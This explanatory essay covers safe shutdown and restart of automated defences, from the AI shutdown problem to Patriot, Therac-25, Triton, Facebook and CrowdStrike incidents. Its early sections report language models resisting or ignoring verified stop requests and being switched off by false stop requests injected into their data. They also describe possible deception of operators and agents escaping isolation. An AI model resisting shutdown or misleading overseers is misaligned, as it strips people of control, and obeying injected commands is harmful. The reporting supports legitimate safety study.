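Thornley defines the shutdown problem as designing an agent that shuts down when someone presses its shutdown button, does not try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Not causing the press matters for a guard robot because one that preferred to be off could misbehave until an officer stopped it, leaving the fence unpatrolled.

He proves three theorems about agents whose preferences meet fairly ordinary conditions. Roughly, an agent that cares whether its shutdown button is pressed will try to cause or prevent the press, depending on which it prefers. Agents discriminating enough to be useful will often have such a preference. The more an agent cares about later results, the more it will give up now to influence whether the button is pressed. A robot that plans patrols a month ahead might therefore sacrifice an hour's guarding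 today to avoid a week in the workshop.

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) objects that preferences can depend on what someone has asked for. His dog would rather eat something it has found in the street, but drops it when told to. A request to stop is also evidence that something is wrong, so an agent that cares about people's wishes may want to shut down when asked. Thorstad concludes that the arguments need many more assumptions before they show that AI could cause an existential catastrophe. But he discusses only such catastrophes, and a site needs its robots to stop in far smaller emergencies, where a robot has less reason to think that carrying on would be terrible.

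One proposed solution is to train agents to have no preference between a longer and a shorter run. Cullen and colleagues did this with simple simulated agents. Thorstad replies that such agents pass up good opportunities to keep working, and that the loss can be arbitrarily large. A patrol robot trained this way might not recharge in time to finish the night.

### Tests on language models

In 2025, researchers found that some language models sometimes interfered with their own shutdown in tests. This does not mean that models generally resist being stopped. Thorstad points out that the evidence came from a single kind of task in which continuing would have done no significant harm. Most of the resistance that persisted after explicit instructions came from one of the thirteen models tested. When other researchers made the instructions even clearer, the three leading models they tested stopped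 resisting.

A larger test, *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, October 2026), inserted stop requests into recordings of software work and asked seven models to continue from there. The models had a tool for checking whether each request carried the operator's signature. Across 63,000 trials, they failed to comply with 0.8% to 3.6% of requests, depending on the set of tasks. The highest failure rate was 11.7%, for Qwen 3.8 27B on one set. GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 stayed at or below 0.3% on every set.

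Some models confirmed that a request to stop was genuine but still carried on, often giving the unfinished task as their reason. Others received a warning that they had almost used up their budget and should stop, but treated it as a reason to hurry.

Fable 5 complied with every request in one set when it had the signature tool, but failed to comply with 23% in an earlier round without it. Biyani and colleagues also hid false stop requests in data that the models read while working. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which usually obeyed genuine requests, stopped for 26 of the 32 false ones. Qwen stopped for none, but had ignored almost half of the genuine requests on the same set of tasks. Without signature checks, making a guard robot more obedient may also make it easier for an intruder to switch off.

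Each trial recorded a model's response to one request and blocked any commands the model tried to run, so the test did not show whether a working system would have shut down. It covered only software work. It also could not detect a model that prevents the request from being made, for example by misleading its operator, and such a model would get a perfect score. Models may behave differently when they recognise a test, though two AI models judged that the recordings of real developers' work looked less like tests.

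Even the best results would be poor for an emergency stop. At a failure rate of 0.3%, about one request in 333 would fail, which is too unreliable for a weapon's stop button.

### Putting the stop out of the robot's reach

Perez finds that engineers have made real progress on the problem of systems resisting interruption, but have no robust solution yet. Until they do, a site should assume that a learning robot might resist being stopped, and should make sure that the stop works anyway. The emergency button should cut power to the motors through a safety circuit that the robot's learned program cannot alter. The program should also have no access to the watchdog's time limit or the list of officers who hold keys.

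Withdrawing a robot's permissions can stop programs that a power cut doesn't reach. Suppose the gates at the example site obey a patrol robot only while it holds a permit that the control room renews every few seconds. When the officers stop renewing it, the gates ignore the robot and any other program it has passed its orders to. *Human Control* (2023) makes a related distinction between a system deciding to obey and actually shutting down, which must include shutting down any subordinate agents.

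A permission fails if the software that enforces it fails. Perez recounts that in the July 2026 test that led to the Hugging Face break-in, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate. A physical break in the weapon's firing circuit is therefore safer than a permission alone.

The officers also need a view of the yard that does not come through the robot. If the robot's program chooses which pictures they see, it can influence whether anyone presses the button, however reliable the button is. A fixed camera on a separate cable would help.

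None of this prevents the bias that Orseau and Armstrong describe, because a robot can obey every stop and still learn to avoid the car park. Staff would have to compare the robot's patrols before and after a series of stops to notice that it no longer visits part of the fence.

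## What can go wrong when the defences are switched back on?

A patrol robot that avoids the car park after a series of stops leaves a gap in the patrol. Re-arming a weapon can cause much more harm if the person who gives the command misunderstands what the command will do. A US Army officer made this mistake during the invasion of Iraq in 2003.

### The order to get ready

In March 2003, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado and killed both men aboard. The system had misidentified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and the rules allowed the crew to fire in self-defence. According to New Lines Magazine's *A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026), inquiries later found that the Tornado's transponder had failed to identify it as friendly. The Patriot crew also lacked training and a piece of equipment that might have prevented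 the shot.

According to Hawley, commanders apparently wanted another check before the Patriot fired at anything else. They ordered the batteries to put their launchers on standby but left the system in automatic mode. It kept tracking objects and selecting targets, but could not fire until somebody returned a launcher to ready.

On 2 April, electromagnetic interference with the radar caused the system to report a ballistic missile that did not exist. The tactical director, an officer at the battalion's command post, ordered "Bring your launchers to ready." He wanted the batteries to prepare, but they were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired without any further command. As the interceptor approached the place where the missile should have been, it began searching with its own seeker and detected a US Navy F/A-18. It destroyed the jet and killed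 the pilot.

An earlier report on how the Army fitted the Patriot to its operators, *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), differs on one point, stating that the system had misclassified the jet itself as a ballistic missile. If so, better identification of aircraft might have prevented the shot. It would have helped much less if the launcher fired at empty sky and the interceptor happened to meet a jet there.

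### Why the launcher fired

The tactical director's order was dangerous only because the batteries were in automatic mode. In semi-automatic mode, the same order would have readied the launchers, but an operator would still have had to approve the shot. Hawley thinks the director either did not know which mode the batteries were in or forgot in the rush. The mode was easy to overlook because a launcher on standby behaves the same way in both modes.

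The wording of the order made matters worse. "Ready" usually describes a stage before acting, when there is still time to change one's mind, but for these launchers it meant free to fire. An order such as "release the launchers to fire" would have been harder to misunderstand, and someone might have questioned it. Still, a director who knew the mode would probably not have given either order just to prepare, so showing him the mode seems more useful than changing the wording.

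The false track prompted the order, but the Army had reason to expect such errors. Hawley reports that a series of operational tests had shown the Patriot misclassifying what it tracked, and that operators' training did not cover this. Of the 11 targets that American Patriot units fired on during the main combat phase of the war, nine were ballistic missiles and two (18%) were friendly aircraft. A safe re-arming procedure has to allow for the possibility that the threat on the screen is false.

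The crew also had very little time. A ballistic missile arrives too quickly for people to direct each step of an interception, which is why the automatic mode had become attractive. The commanders' arrangement added to the pressure, because a crew that ends standby only when a missile appears always re-arms the weapon when there is something to shoot at and hardly any time to check what it is.

The officers at the example site could make the same mistake. Suppose they stop the weapon to protect the contractor, leave it on standby in automatic mode, and decide to re-arm it only if the fence alarm sounds. A guard checking the fence might set off the next alarm. If they re-armed the weapon while the yard was empty, they would have time to notice that they had chosen the wrong mode, but the weapon would then be armed through many quiet hours, when it could shoot somebody by mistake.

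The commanders had few alternatives. Hawley describes the Patriot's automatic mode as mostly all-or-none, with few points at which operators can influence what the program does. Operators had no good opportunity to check a target before the system fired, so the commanders created one by keeping the launchers on standby. This may well have prevented other mistaken shots, because a false track that appeared during standby did no harm unless someone ended the standby.

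### Was the tactical director to blame?

An Army board of inquiry recommended that a general should reprimand the tactical director for failing to stop the engagement. Operators can abort a Patriot missile in flight, and the board decided that there was enough evidence after the launch to do so.

Hawley calls this an obvious case of hindsight bias, the tendency to think an outcome was easier to foresee than it was. He considers the reprimand unwarranted because the crews in both incidents did what the Army had trained them to do and their commanders encouraged. He also doubts that the launch crew knew for certain they had hit an F/A-18, since the system had labelled their target a ballistic missile.

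His defence of the director is fairly convincing, but he is not a neutral witness. He had warned the Army about relying on automatic mode in a 1992 paper, and the incident supports what he had been saying for years. The boards' full reports are classified, so outsiders cannot check what evidence the director had in the seconds after the launch. Even if that evidence justified an abort, punishing the director would not have fixed the mode, the false track or the order to use standby in this way.

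The Army's investigation blamed training as well as the director. Hawley quotes its conclusion that the Patriot was "too lethal" for crews "trained to such a limited standard". Training had emphasised rote drills, and the Army tended to put inexperienced people in key posts. The organisation's culture encouraged crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system without question. Practising re-arming as a fixed routine makes a crew faster at it, but speed did not help on 2 April.

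The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, recommended training on confusing scenarios with surprises that the briefing hadn't mentioned. The Army later added such incidents to its training, taught operators to question the system's classifications, and increased oversight of decisions to fire. But Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar mistakes still occurred in tests of new Patriot software, especially when events departed from the script.

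### When continuing takes one key

Restarting the Patriot's launchers took one command, and the officer who gave it misunderstood it. A restart can also be so easy that the operator hardly thinks about it.

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled machine that treated cancer patients with radiation. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reports six known accidents between June 1985 and January 1987 in which the machine gave massive overdoses, causing deaths and serious injuries.

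When the machine detected a fault, it stopped in one of two ways. *The Operator Interface*, an online extract from the investigation, explains that a "treatment suspend" required a complete reset. After a "treatment pause", used for less serious faults, the operator could press the P key to continue with the same settings. The machine allowed this up to five times before it required a reset.

In July 1985, at a clinic in Ontario, the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine stopped five seconds into a woman's treatment. The console showed that treatment had paused and that she had received no dose, so the operator pressed P to resume. The machine stopped again in the same way, and the operator kept trying, making five attempts in all. The manufacturer later estimated that the patient had received between 13,000 and 17,000 rads, compared with about 200 for a normal single dose.

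The following March, an operator in Texas typed "x" for X-rays when she meant "e" for an electron beam, noticed the mistake and corrected it. As the second part of *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* describes, the screen showed that the beam was ready. When she turned it on, the machine paused the treatment, which indicated a low-priority problem, and displayed "Malfunction 54". She pressed P and the beam came on again. The software had not properly carried out her correction, and the patient received a huge overdose. He was alone in a shielded room, the video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken. He died five months later.

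Even without the P key, these patients would have received the first burst of radiation, which was already dangerous. The key let the operators repeat it. It was a reasonable convenience for trivial faults, but it relied on the machine's classification of faults. The machine wrongly classified these faults as trivial and also misreported how much radiation it had delivered. An operator who trusted the console had no reason to suspect either error.

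Operators were also used to frequent faults that did no harm. The same habit could form in the control room at the example site. Suppose a patrol robot stops 200 times because of foxes and plastic bags for every time it stops because its brakes are failing. An officer who always presses "continue" without looking will be right 99.5% of the time. Telling that officer to be more careful will probably achieve little. It would be better to reduce needless stops and to have the robot block a quick restart when the same fault soon returns. The Therac-25 had a limit of this kind, but it allowed five attempts, which is far too many if each one can injure somebody.

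### When the cause is still there

Even a cautious operator who fully resets and inspects the equipment might restart it with the original problem in place. This seems to have happened at the Saudi petrochemical plant where attackers planted malware known as Triton in the safety controllers. The malware was meant to disable the plant's automatic shutdown while everything appeared to work normally.

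The accidental shutdown that Perez says led to the malware's discovery was apparently the second. In an indictment unsealed in 2022, US prosecutors alleged that the malware caused two automatic emergency shutdowns at the plant in 2017. According to press reports, largely of a 2019 talk by a specialist who had helped to investigate, a controller shut down part of the plant in June, engineers attributed this to an ordinary fault, and the plant went back into operation. The second shutdown followed in August.

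If the reports are right, the plant ran for about two months with attackers inside its safety system. Nobody was hurt, and the engineers' diagnosis was reasonable, since equipment fails far more often than anyone tampers with it. But a safety controller that stops a plant for no clear reason deserves more suspicion than a pump that does the same, because an attacker has much more to gain from tampering with the controller.

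Some invented figures show how suspicion should grow. Suppose tampering causes one in a hundred unexpected stops at the example site and ordinary faults cause the rest. An inspection finds the cause of 80% of ordinary faults but never detects tampering. If the inspection finds nothing, the chance that the stop was due to tampering is

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.2) = 4.8%

The officers restart the system, and it stops again, still without explanation. If tampering always causes a second stop and an unexplained ordinary fault does so one time in ten, the chance of tampering is now about a third. If an inspection is better at finding worn parts than intruders, finding nothing is a reason for more concern.

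The calculation helps only if the staff admit they have no explanation for the stop. At the Saudi plant, they reportedly thought they had one. A mistaken explanation can be worse than none because staff stop looking for the cause. It would be sensible to check what else should be true if the explanation is correct. For example, if a faulty part caused the stop, the part should fail a bench test, and a replacement should not stop in the same way.

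The return of two AI models that Anthropic withdrew in June 2026, after a US government export-control order, was more deliberate. The government justified the order by citing a demonstrated method of bypassing the models' safeguards. Perez reports that Anthropic trained a classifier, a program that screens requests, to block that method, and that access returned in stages. Anthropic had therefore addressed the problem the government had cited before the models were fully available again. This is limited evidence of safety, though, because other methods might still work.

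The law gives little guidance about when a stopped system may resume. Perez examined 40 documents that govern AI in the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contain binding requirements about stopping, and none fully specifies when operation may start again.

### When the machine resets itself

Some robots can resume without anyone deciding that they should. Husarion's *EMU Configuration*, a page from the manual for a wheeled robot called the Panther, describes a small switch that determines how an emergency stop ends:

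| Switch position | What clears the stop |
|---|---|
| A | Someone resets the emergency button, then sends a command through the robot's computer |
| B, the default | Someone sends the computer command |
| C | Nothing more, once the problem has gone or someone has released the button |

In position C, which the manual calls "the least safe config", the robot can operate again as soon as every cause of a stop has cleared. The button, an external safety device, a fault in the motor controllers, or a loss of communication with the robot's computer can each cause a stop.

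A patrol robot may stop because a loose cable has lost contact. If a technician moves the cable while inspecting it, the contact can return and clear the stop without anyone choosing to reset it. If the patrol program is still sending drive commands, the robot may then start moving with the technician's hand in the way. Machine-safety standards do not allow even a deliberate reset to cause a restart.

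The default is much safer because somebody has to send a command, and the command will fail if the button is still pressed. However, that person can use a web page or a gamepad and may have no view of the robot. In position A, someone normally has to go to the robot and reset its button. If something other than the button caused the stop, that person must press the button and release it again. The walk is useful in itself, since anyone standing at the robot will notice a colleague underneath it. (A further setting allows an external safety device to take the place of the button, which removes this advantage.)

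Automatic resumption is sensible for some kinds of stop. The protective stop on MiR's factory robots can clear itself because the scanner that detected the obstacle can also detect that the path is clear. An emergency stop is different because a person may have pressed the button in response to something the robot cannot detect, such as smoke in a building or a colleague climbing a ladder nearby. When someone releases the button, the robot still cannot detect whether that hazard has gone.

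Staff at a site with many robots will still be tempted to use position C. If six patrol robots each lose radio contact five times a night, an officer has to send 30 resets, and will soon send them without looking. It would be reasonable to let a robot resume by itself after a brief radio failure if its scanner shows a clear path, and to require a person to reset it after any other kind of stop. The Panther's switch can't do this because it applies the same rule to all stops.

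The switch is also hidden under a service cover, so two robots that look identical can behave differently when somebody releases the button. The Patriot's launchers would likewise behave differently when someone ended their standby. Husarion tells users to trigger a stop and reset it themselves to find out what their settings do.

### When nobody restarts the machine

Some machines become less reliable the longer they run, as the Patriot once did. A cautious manager who responds to these cases by switching things off and on as rarely as possible could therefore make this problem worse.

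On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit an American barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 people. According to the US General Accounting Office's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), the Patriot battery defending the area failed to track the missile because of a software problem that grew worse the longer the system ran. The battery had been running continuously for more than 100 hours, and it looked for the Scud in the wrong place. It fired no missiles, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure*.

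The battery's clock counted tenths of a second from the moment the system started. To convert the count into seconds, the computer multiplied it by one tenth, but one tenth has no exact form in the binary numbers that computers use. The stored value was too small by about 0.000000095. Over 100 hours the clock counted 3.6 million tenths, so the error came to

3,600,000 × 0.000000095 ≈ 0.34 seconds

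Bad.Technology's *Patriot Missile Floating-Point Bug Misses Incoming Scud, 28 US Soldiers Killed* says the radar's search area shifted by 687 metres as a result, which implies the missile was travelling at about two kilometres a second. The error grows in proportion to running time, so it would have been about 55 metres after eight hours and 137 metres after twenty.

GAO estimated that the radar would look in the wrong place after about 20 hours. The battery at Dhahran had therefore been of little use against Scuds for some 80 hours, although it was switched on and nobody had declared it out of service. In the terms used for the example site, this was an off period that the crew did not know about, so they had no reason to arrange a substitute.

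Restarting the system would have set the clock back to zero. The crew did not know they needed to restart it, because the Patriot's developers had not expected anyone to run it continuously for so long. The Army had corrected the software by 16 February and later warned users about very long running times, but did not say how long was too long. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack. A restart would have given the battery a chance to intercept the Scud, but it might not have saved the people in the barracks, since experts still dispute how many Scuds the Patriot destroyed in that war.

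Regular restarts add little risk by comparison. If the crew does a two-minute restart every twelve hours, the battery is off for four minutes a day, or about 24 hours a year. At the example site, that much time off raised the share of random attacks that succeed from 1% to about 1.27%. Varying the restart times would make it harder for an attacker to wait for one, and a site with two weapons could restart them one at a time.

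People can also respond to a bad restart by making the next one almost impossible. After the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units, barred them from firing without specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that a ballistic missile often arrives too quickly for a unit to get permission, so the decision in effect took the Patriot out of the war. No more ballistic missiles came, which he attributes to luck. Similar restrictions were still in force when he wrote in 2017.

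After a mistaken shot, the officers at the example site might react in the same way and leave the weapon on standby until the site director approves its use. If it usually takes ten minutes to reach the director, an intruder who needs eight minutes to get through a locked gate will be past it before the weapon can fire. The control room will still list the weapon as working, so nobody will post extra guards.

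## Can a defence that has been shut down always be restored?

A weapon held on standby until the site director approves its use still works, and one command reactivates it. Other shutdowns are much harder, or impossible, to undo. Engineers design some devices to disable themselves permanently, and sometimes the failure that stops a defence also disables the computers, doors or radios that people need to restore it.

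### A command, a visit or a new device

Suppose an officer at the example site stops a patrol robot and nothing is broken. Two commands, a reset and a restart, get it working again within a minute. If the robot's program crashes every time it starts, the robot can't act on either command, so a technician has to go out and repair it, which might take an hour. If a fire has destroyed the robot, the site needs a new one, and the supplier may take weeks to deliver it.

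Even when a command should be enough to undo a stop, someone may have to visit the machine because of where it stopped. *Physical AI*, a survey of robots that learn (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), counts recovery among the field's fundamental challenges and points out that a failure can leave a robot in a state from which it cannot continue its original plan. A patrol robot that halts with a wheel over a kerb may accept the restart command but still be unable to move.

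Officers should know what it takes to undo a shutdown before they order one. Suppose two buttons stop the same weapon, but one shutdown takes a minute to undo and the other takes two months. An officer in a hurry will probably press whichever button is closer, so the button for the two-month shutdown should be under a cover and need more keys than the other.

### Weapons meant to stay off

Some American nuclear weapons have features that disable them if the wrong people get hold of them. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of its handbook on nuclear weapons, describes three ways to prevent unauthorised use, though not every weapon has all of them:

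- A permissive action link is a coded lock that prevents arming or launching until someone enters the right code.
- A command disablement system lets a person disable essential components without violence, which leaves the warhead inoperable.
- An active protection system senses an attempt to reach critical components and automatically damages or destroys them.

A crew with the right code can open the coded lock in the field, but a code cannot repair a component that the active protection system has destroyed. A warhead disabled by command would presumably also have to go back to specialists, although the handbook does not cover whether or how they could restore it.

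A coded lock alone may not be enough to protect a captured nuclear weapon. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996) describes coded locks as delaying unauthorised people, and a captor who keeps a weapon for months can have enough time to get past the lock. Disabling the weapon protects against this, even if its owners never recover it.

The risk of capture has also influenced which weapons have locks. The computer scientist Steven Bellovin writes on a Columbia University page that Navy weapons had no permissive action links because there was little risk of capture at sea and communicating with submarines was difficult. Instead, crews followed elaborate procedures involving several keys and many people. According to the handbook, submarine crews now need a code from outside to launch a missile.

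Permanent disablement is expensive after a false alarm. Let r be the probability that an alarm is genuine, H the harm if the enemy gets a working weapon, and C the cost of destroying the weapon needlessly. If destroying it prevents all of that harm, it is worthwhile when

r × H > (1 − r) × C, or r > C / (H + C)

If H is a million times C, the owners should destroy the weapon even if the chance that the alarm is genuine is only about one in a million. This may be roughly true of a nuclear warhead, since its owners have others. If H is only twice C, they should destroy the weapon only if the chance that the alarm is genuine is more than one in three.

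The example site's weapon is probably closer to the second case. Suppose it has a tamper sensor that gives a false alarm once every five years, and a replacement takes 60 days to arrive. The weapon is then unavailable for an average of 12 days a year. If the sensor instead locked the weapon until a technician spent two hours inspecting it, the average would be 24 minutes a year.

Another drawback of a guard weapon that destroys itself is that an intruder could disable it by setting off the tamper sensor. Disabling a stolen warhead defeats the thief, who wants it to work, but an intruder at the example site mostly wants the weapon out of the way.

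As a compromise, a stolen patrol robot could erase the secret codes that let it open gates and message the control room. The thief would then have a robot that the site's other machines won't respond to. If the alarm was false, a technician can load new codes in the workshop, and the site loses the robot only for an afternoon.

The same conflict arises with ordinary computers. myctrl.tools' *Automatic Disabling Of System* reproduces a US government security control for systems that disable themselves when they detect a serious violation. Under its guidance, organisations should consider whether disabling a system automatically would conflict with their need to keep operating.

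### Locked out by the same failure

On 4 October 2021, a command run during routine maintenance disconnected all of Facebook's data centres from one another, and engineers also lost most of their usual means of reconnecting them. According to the account Facebook (2021) published the next day, the command was meant to check the network's capacity. Facebook had a program to block dangerous commands, but a bug stopped it from blocking this one.

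An automatic precaution then made things worse. Facebook runs servers that give the rest of the internet the addresses of its services. It had designed them to stop advertising their own location if they lost contact with the data centres, because it assumed this meant the network connection was unhealthy. This time they all lost contact at once and stopped advertising, so nobody could reach them even though they were still running. The patrol robots' watchdog timers could cause a similar problem if the radio failed.

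The engineers could not reach the data centres through the normal network or the separate emergency network. Many of their diagnostic tools had stopped working because they relied on the servers that had withdrawn. Facebook sent people to the buildings, but its own security slowed them down by making the buildings hard to enter and the equipment hard to modify, even on site. The outage lasted more than five hours, according to Data Center Frontier's *Facebook* (2021).

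Facebook could not safely turn everything on at once either. Power use at individual data centres had dropped by tens of megawatts, and a sudden rise could have damaged electrical systems or caused new crashes. The engineers increased the load gradually, as they had practised in drills that took a service or a whole region offline, though they had never practised losing the entire network between the data centres.

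Facebook concluded that better everyday security was worth a slower recovery from a rare outage. That is reasonable for a company whose buildings stayed secure while its websites were down. It is less convincing for a site whose defences are off, because locks that delay the repair crew also prolong the period when the site is most exposed.

The example site could lock itself out with far less equipment. Suppose the weapon restarts only after a login server has checked the officers' cards. If the server crashes, somebody has to enter the server room to restart it, and the badge reader on that door checks badges with the same server. Each part of this arrangement is sensible, but together they prevent the officers from restarting the weapon. A mechanical key to the server room would solve the problem, provided the site doesn't keep it in an electronic key cabinet that uses the same server.

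### Seventy-eight minutes and ten days

Even when people know the fault and have a repair ready, they may need to apply it to one machine at a time. CrowdStrike sells a security program that watches computers for signs of attack and can respond automatically. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company sent out a file at 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024 to help the program gather data on possible new attack techniques. The file contained an error, which the company's checking software missed because of a bug. Windows crashed when the security program read the file.

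CrowdStrike withdrew the file at 05:27, 78 minutes later. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the file had by then affected about 8.5 million Windows devices. This was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many belonged to organisations that run critical services.

Withdrawing the file protected computers that had not yet received it, but did not repair the others. CrowdStrike's *Statement on Falcon Content Update for Windows Hosts* advised people to restart an affected computer so that it had a chance to download the corrected file. It recommended using a network cable, which connects faster than Wi-Fi. If the computer crashed again, somebody had to start it in a restricted mode and repair it by hand. TechRadar's *Microsoft believes 8.5 million devices were affected by CrowdStrike update outage* explains that staff had to do this on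 every affected computer unless their administrators could automate it.

Many systems were back within hours. CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024) reports that by the evening of 29 July, ten days after the faulty update, the number of its Windows sensors online was about 99% of what it had been before the update. This percentage includes computers that never crashed, so it does not show how many of the 8.5 million that did crash were still out of action.

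Some cautious customers had chosen to run an older version of CrowdStrike's security program. This did not necessarily protect them, because their choice applied only to the program and not to the small data files CrowdStrike sent to it. CrowdStrike has since promised to send such files to a few machines first and to give customers more control over when they arrive.

Suppose a faulty update disables the controllers for all thirty sections of the example site's fence. Two technicians repairing them by hand, at 20 minutes per controller, would need five hours. If the site had updated one section first and waited before updating the rest, it would have lost only that section, for 20 minutes.

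### How long can the substitutes hold?

Whether five hours is too long depends on the compensatory measures. A site can restore a defence before its substitutes give out if

inspection + authentication + start-up + testing < time the substitutes can hold

Authentication here means confirming that the people ordering the restart are authorised to do so. Suppose the example site has stopped its weapon, and the extra guards can hold their positions for 240 minutes before they need relief. Inspection takes 60 minutes, authentication 20, start-up 10 and testing 45. The total is 135 minutes, which leaves 105 to spare.

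This seems to be enough time unless the weapon fails its test. If it fails, the technicians have to inspect it, start it and test it again, which takes another 115 minutes.

| What happens | Minutes needed | Minutes to spare |
|---|---|---|
| Everything works the first time | 135 | 105 |
| The first test fails | 250 | −10 |
| The first test fails, but authentication took place during the inspection | 230 | 10 |
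| As above, but a login failure makes authentication take 110 minutes | 280 | −40 |

If one test in five fails, and a second attempt always succeeds, the average time to restore the weapon is 158 minutes. In one shutdown out of five, the guards would reach their limit before the weapon was back, but a manager who planned around the average would expect to have plenty of time. Doing the authentication during the inspection solves this problem without new equipment, as long as the login system works.

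If the weapon needs a part that takes two days to arrive, speeding up the other steps hardly matters. To cover those two days, the site needs at least twelve four-hour shifts of guards, or substitutes that don't get tired, such as concrete blocks across a gateway. Even if the substitutes can hold for long enough, they may stop fewer attacks than the weapon would, so the site still has a reason to restore it quickly.

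### Restarting while the machine coasts

*Restart-Based Security Mechanisms for Safety-Critical Embedded Systems* (Abdi, Chen and colleagues, 2017) proves a similar condition for computers that control physical machines. A machine takes time to reach a dangerous state, even if an attacker controls it completely. For example, a heater has limited power, so it can't overheat a warehouse instantly. If the computer restarts with clean software soon enough, the attacker never has time to do physical damage.

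In one design, the computer loads its software from storage that nobody can alter while the machine is running. It keeps its network connections closed while a simple safety controller steadies the machine and the computer calculates when the next restart must happen. It sends this time to a separate hardware timer, which accepts only one setting after each restart, so an attacker who breaks in later can't postpone the next one. The computer reconnects to the network and resumes normal work only after the timer is set.

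Let δ be the time until the next restart and T the time the restart takes. The restart time is safe if

- the machine cannot leave its safe region during the whole of δ + T, whatever the attacker makes it do; and
- the safety controller can then bring it back to a state from which it can keep the machine safe indefinitely, without leaving the safe region on the way.

If no value of δ meets both conditions, the network stays disconnected while the safety controller moves the machine further from danger.

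Abdi and colleagues applied this to a simulated warehouse that had to stay between 20°C and 30°C, and to a small laboratory helicopter that must not hit the surface beneath it. The warehouse could run for up to 6,235 seconds (about an hour and three-quarters) before a restart, and the helicopter for at most 1.23 seconds. The helicopter's computer took 0.39 seconds to restart, and its main controller was available only 64.3% of the time on average, compared with 99.9% for the warehouse. The real helicopter stayed safe when the researchers attacked its computer, but a system whose main controller is unavailable more than a third of the time would make slow progress on most tasks.

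A slow restart can make the method impossible. *Software Fault Tolerance for Cyber-Physical Systems via Full System Restart* (Jagtap, Abdi and colleagues, 2018) studies restarts after software faults, during which the motors keep following their last command. That command has to keep the machine safe for one control cycle plus the whole restart. The longer the restart takes, the fewer states the machine can safely restart from, and some machines may have no such state.

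A backup computer can shorten the interruption. *A Timing-Based Framework for Designing Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems under Safety Constraint* (Al Maruf, Niu and colleagues, 2022) compares designs by how long a machine can safely remain in each condition, such as under attack or restarting. In one design, an attack makes one of several differently built controllers crash, and a backup then restores them. The attack and recovery together last at most four control cycles, two for each. Another design alternates between two identical controllers, so that one can restart while the other works. The researchers consider this worthwhile only if restarting is fairly slow.

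A restart may also leave traces of the attack. In an experiment in *REPOSE* (2026), restarting a controller brought the system back to a safe state, but its output later drifted slightly because the attack had disturbed the processor's cache, a small, fast memory. Cleaning up as well as restarting gave the best protection. Cleaning up alone had the lowest overhead but could leave the system unsafe.

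An intruder at the example site needs eight minutes to get through a locked gate, which gives the fence sensors a similar grace period. The guards take six minutes to arrive, so if the sensors restart in 90 seconds and then detect someone already working on the gate, the guards still have up to half a minute to spare. If the sensors have not restarted after 90 seconds, the control room should treat this as an alarm and send the guards. They will arrive after seven and a half minutes, just before an intruder could get through. The site can therefore restart its sensors without posting extra guards first, provided the gates stay locked.

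These proofs cover less than a guarded site needs. Both Abdi's group and Al Maruf's assume the attacker has no physical access to the sensors, but an intruder at a fence may be standing next to one. A heater's limits are also much easier to calculate than a tired guard's or a determined burglar's.

### Keeping a way back

A site can make a lockout less likely by keeping spare credentials offline, such as a card and a written code in a safe with a mechanical lock, but somebody might steal them. Dividing them between two safes in different buildings reduces this risk but makes them slower to collect. The site also has to keep the spares up to date. The Nuclear Weapon Archive, an unofficial website, reports that the codes for American nuclear weapons usually change on a regular schedule. A site that does the same has to replace the written code in the safe each time the code changes.

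Officers also need a way to communicate that does not depend on the equipment they are trying to restore. Facebook's emergency network failed along with its main one. A second cable at the example site would be little help if it shared a trench or a power cabinet with the first. The simplest test is to switch off the main network on a quiet day, with guards already posted, and see whether the second one still works.

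The site should keep a trusted copy of each machine's software where an attacker cannot change it over the network. The copy should include settings and data files, since a small data file crashed millions of computers in 2024. An old copy can bring back faults that have since been corrected. If the Patriot crew at Dhahran had reloaded their system from a copy made before the Army corrected the clock error, the error would have come back. Technicians therefore need to update the copy after every important correction and test it on one machine. Spare parts are also worth storing, because having a circuit board on site can replace a wait of several weeks with a repair of an hour or two.

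Staff should rehearse the whole restoration, including with the login server switched off. Facebook's drills helped it bring its services back smoothly, but had not prepared it for losing every connection at once. Two full rehearsals a year at the example site would take the weapon out of service for about four and a half hours if each goes to plan, but the managers would learn how long each step really takes and whether the guards can hold for four hours.

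## What should authorised people check before they re-arm a defence?

A site needs a restoration procedure before it can rehearse one. Factories have long needed similar procedures, because restarting a machine while somebody is clearing a jam inside it can kill them. Machine safety rules therefore cover the period between a machine stopping and moving again in some detail, but they mostly ignore the harm that leaving it off can cause.

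### First the reset, then the restart

ISO 13850, the international standard for emergency stops, requires a person to cancel a stop deliberately. An earlier edition, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2006), introduced the requirement to reset the stop by hand. Until someone does, no start command, even a deliberate one, may take effect on the stopped equipment.

The same edition says operators should be able to press the button without first considering the consequences. That is sensible for someone who has only a second to act, but it leaves considering the consequences entirely to the people who restart the machine.

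Under IEC 60204-1, a reset may permit a restart but not cause one, according to ABB's *AC500-S safety user manual*, which covers a controller for industrial machines. ISO 13849-1, the standard for the safety-related parts of control systems, also allows a manual reset to work only if all the safeguards are working. If a patrol robot's obstacle scanner has failed, pressing reset should therefore do nothing, and the officer learns of the fault before the robot moves.

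ABB's program waits for the reset signal to change from off to on. If the signal is always on, perhaps because somebody has taped the button down, the program reports an error and keeps the machine off. But the program also has a setting for automatic reset, so a site can configure well-designed safety equipment to reset without anyone pressing the button.

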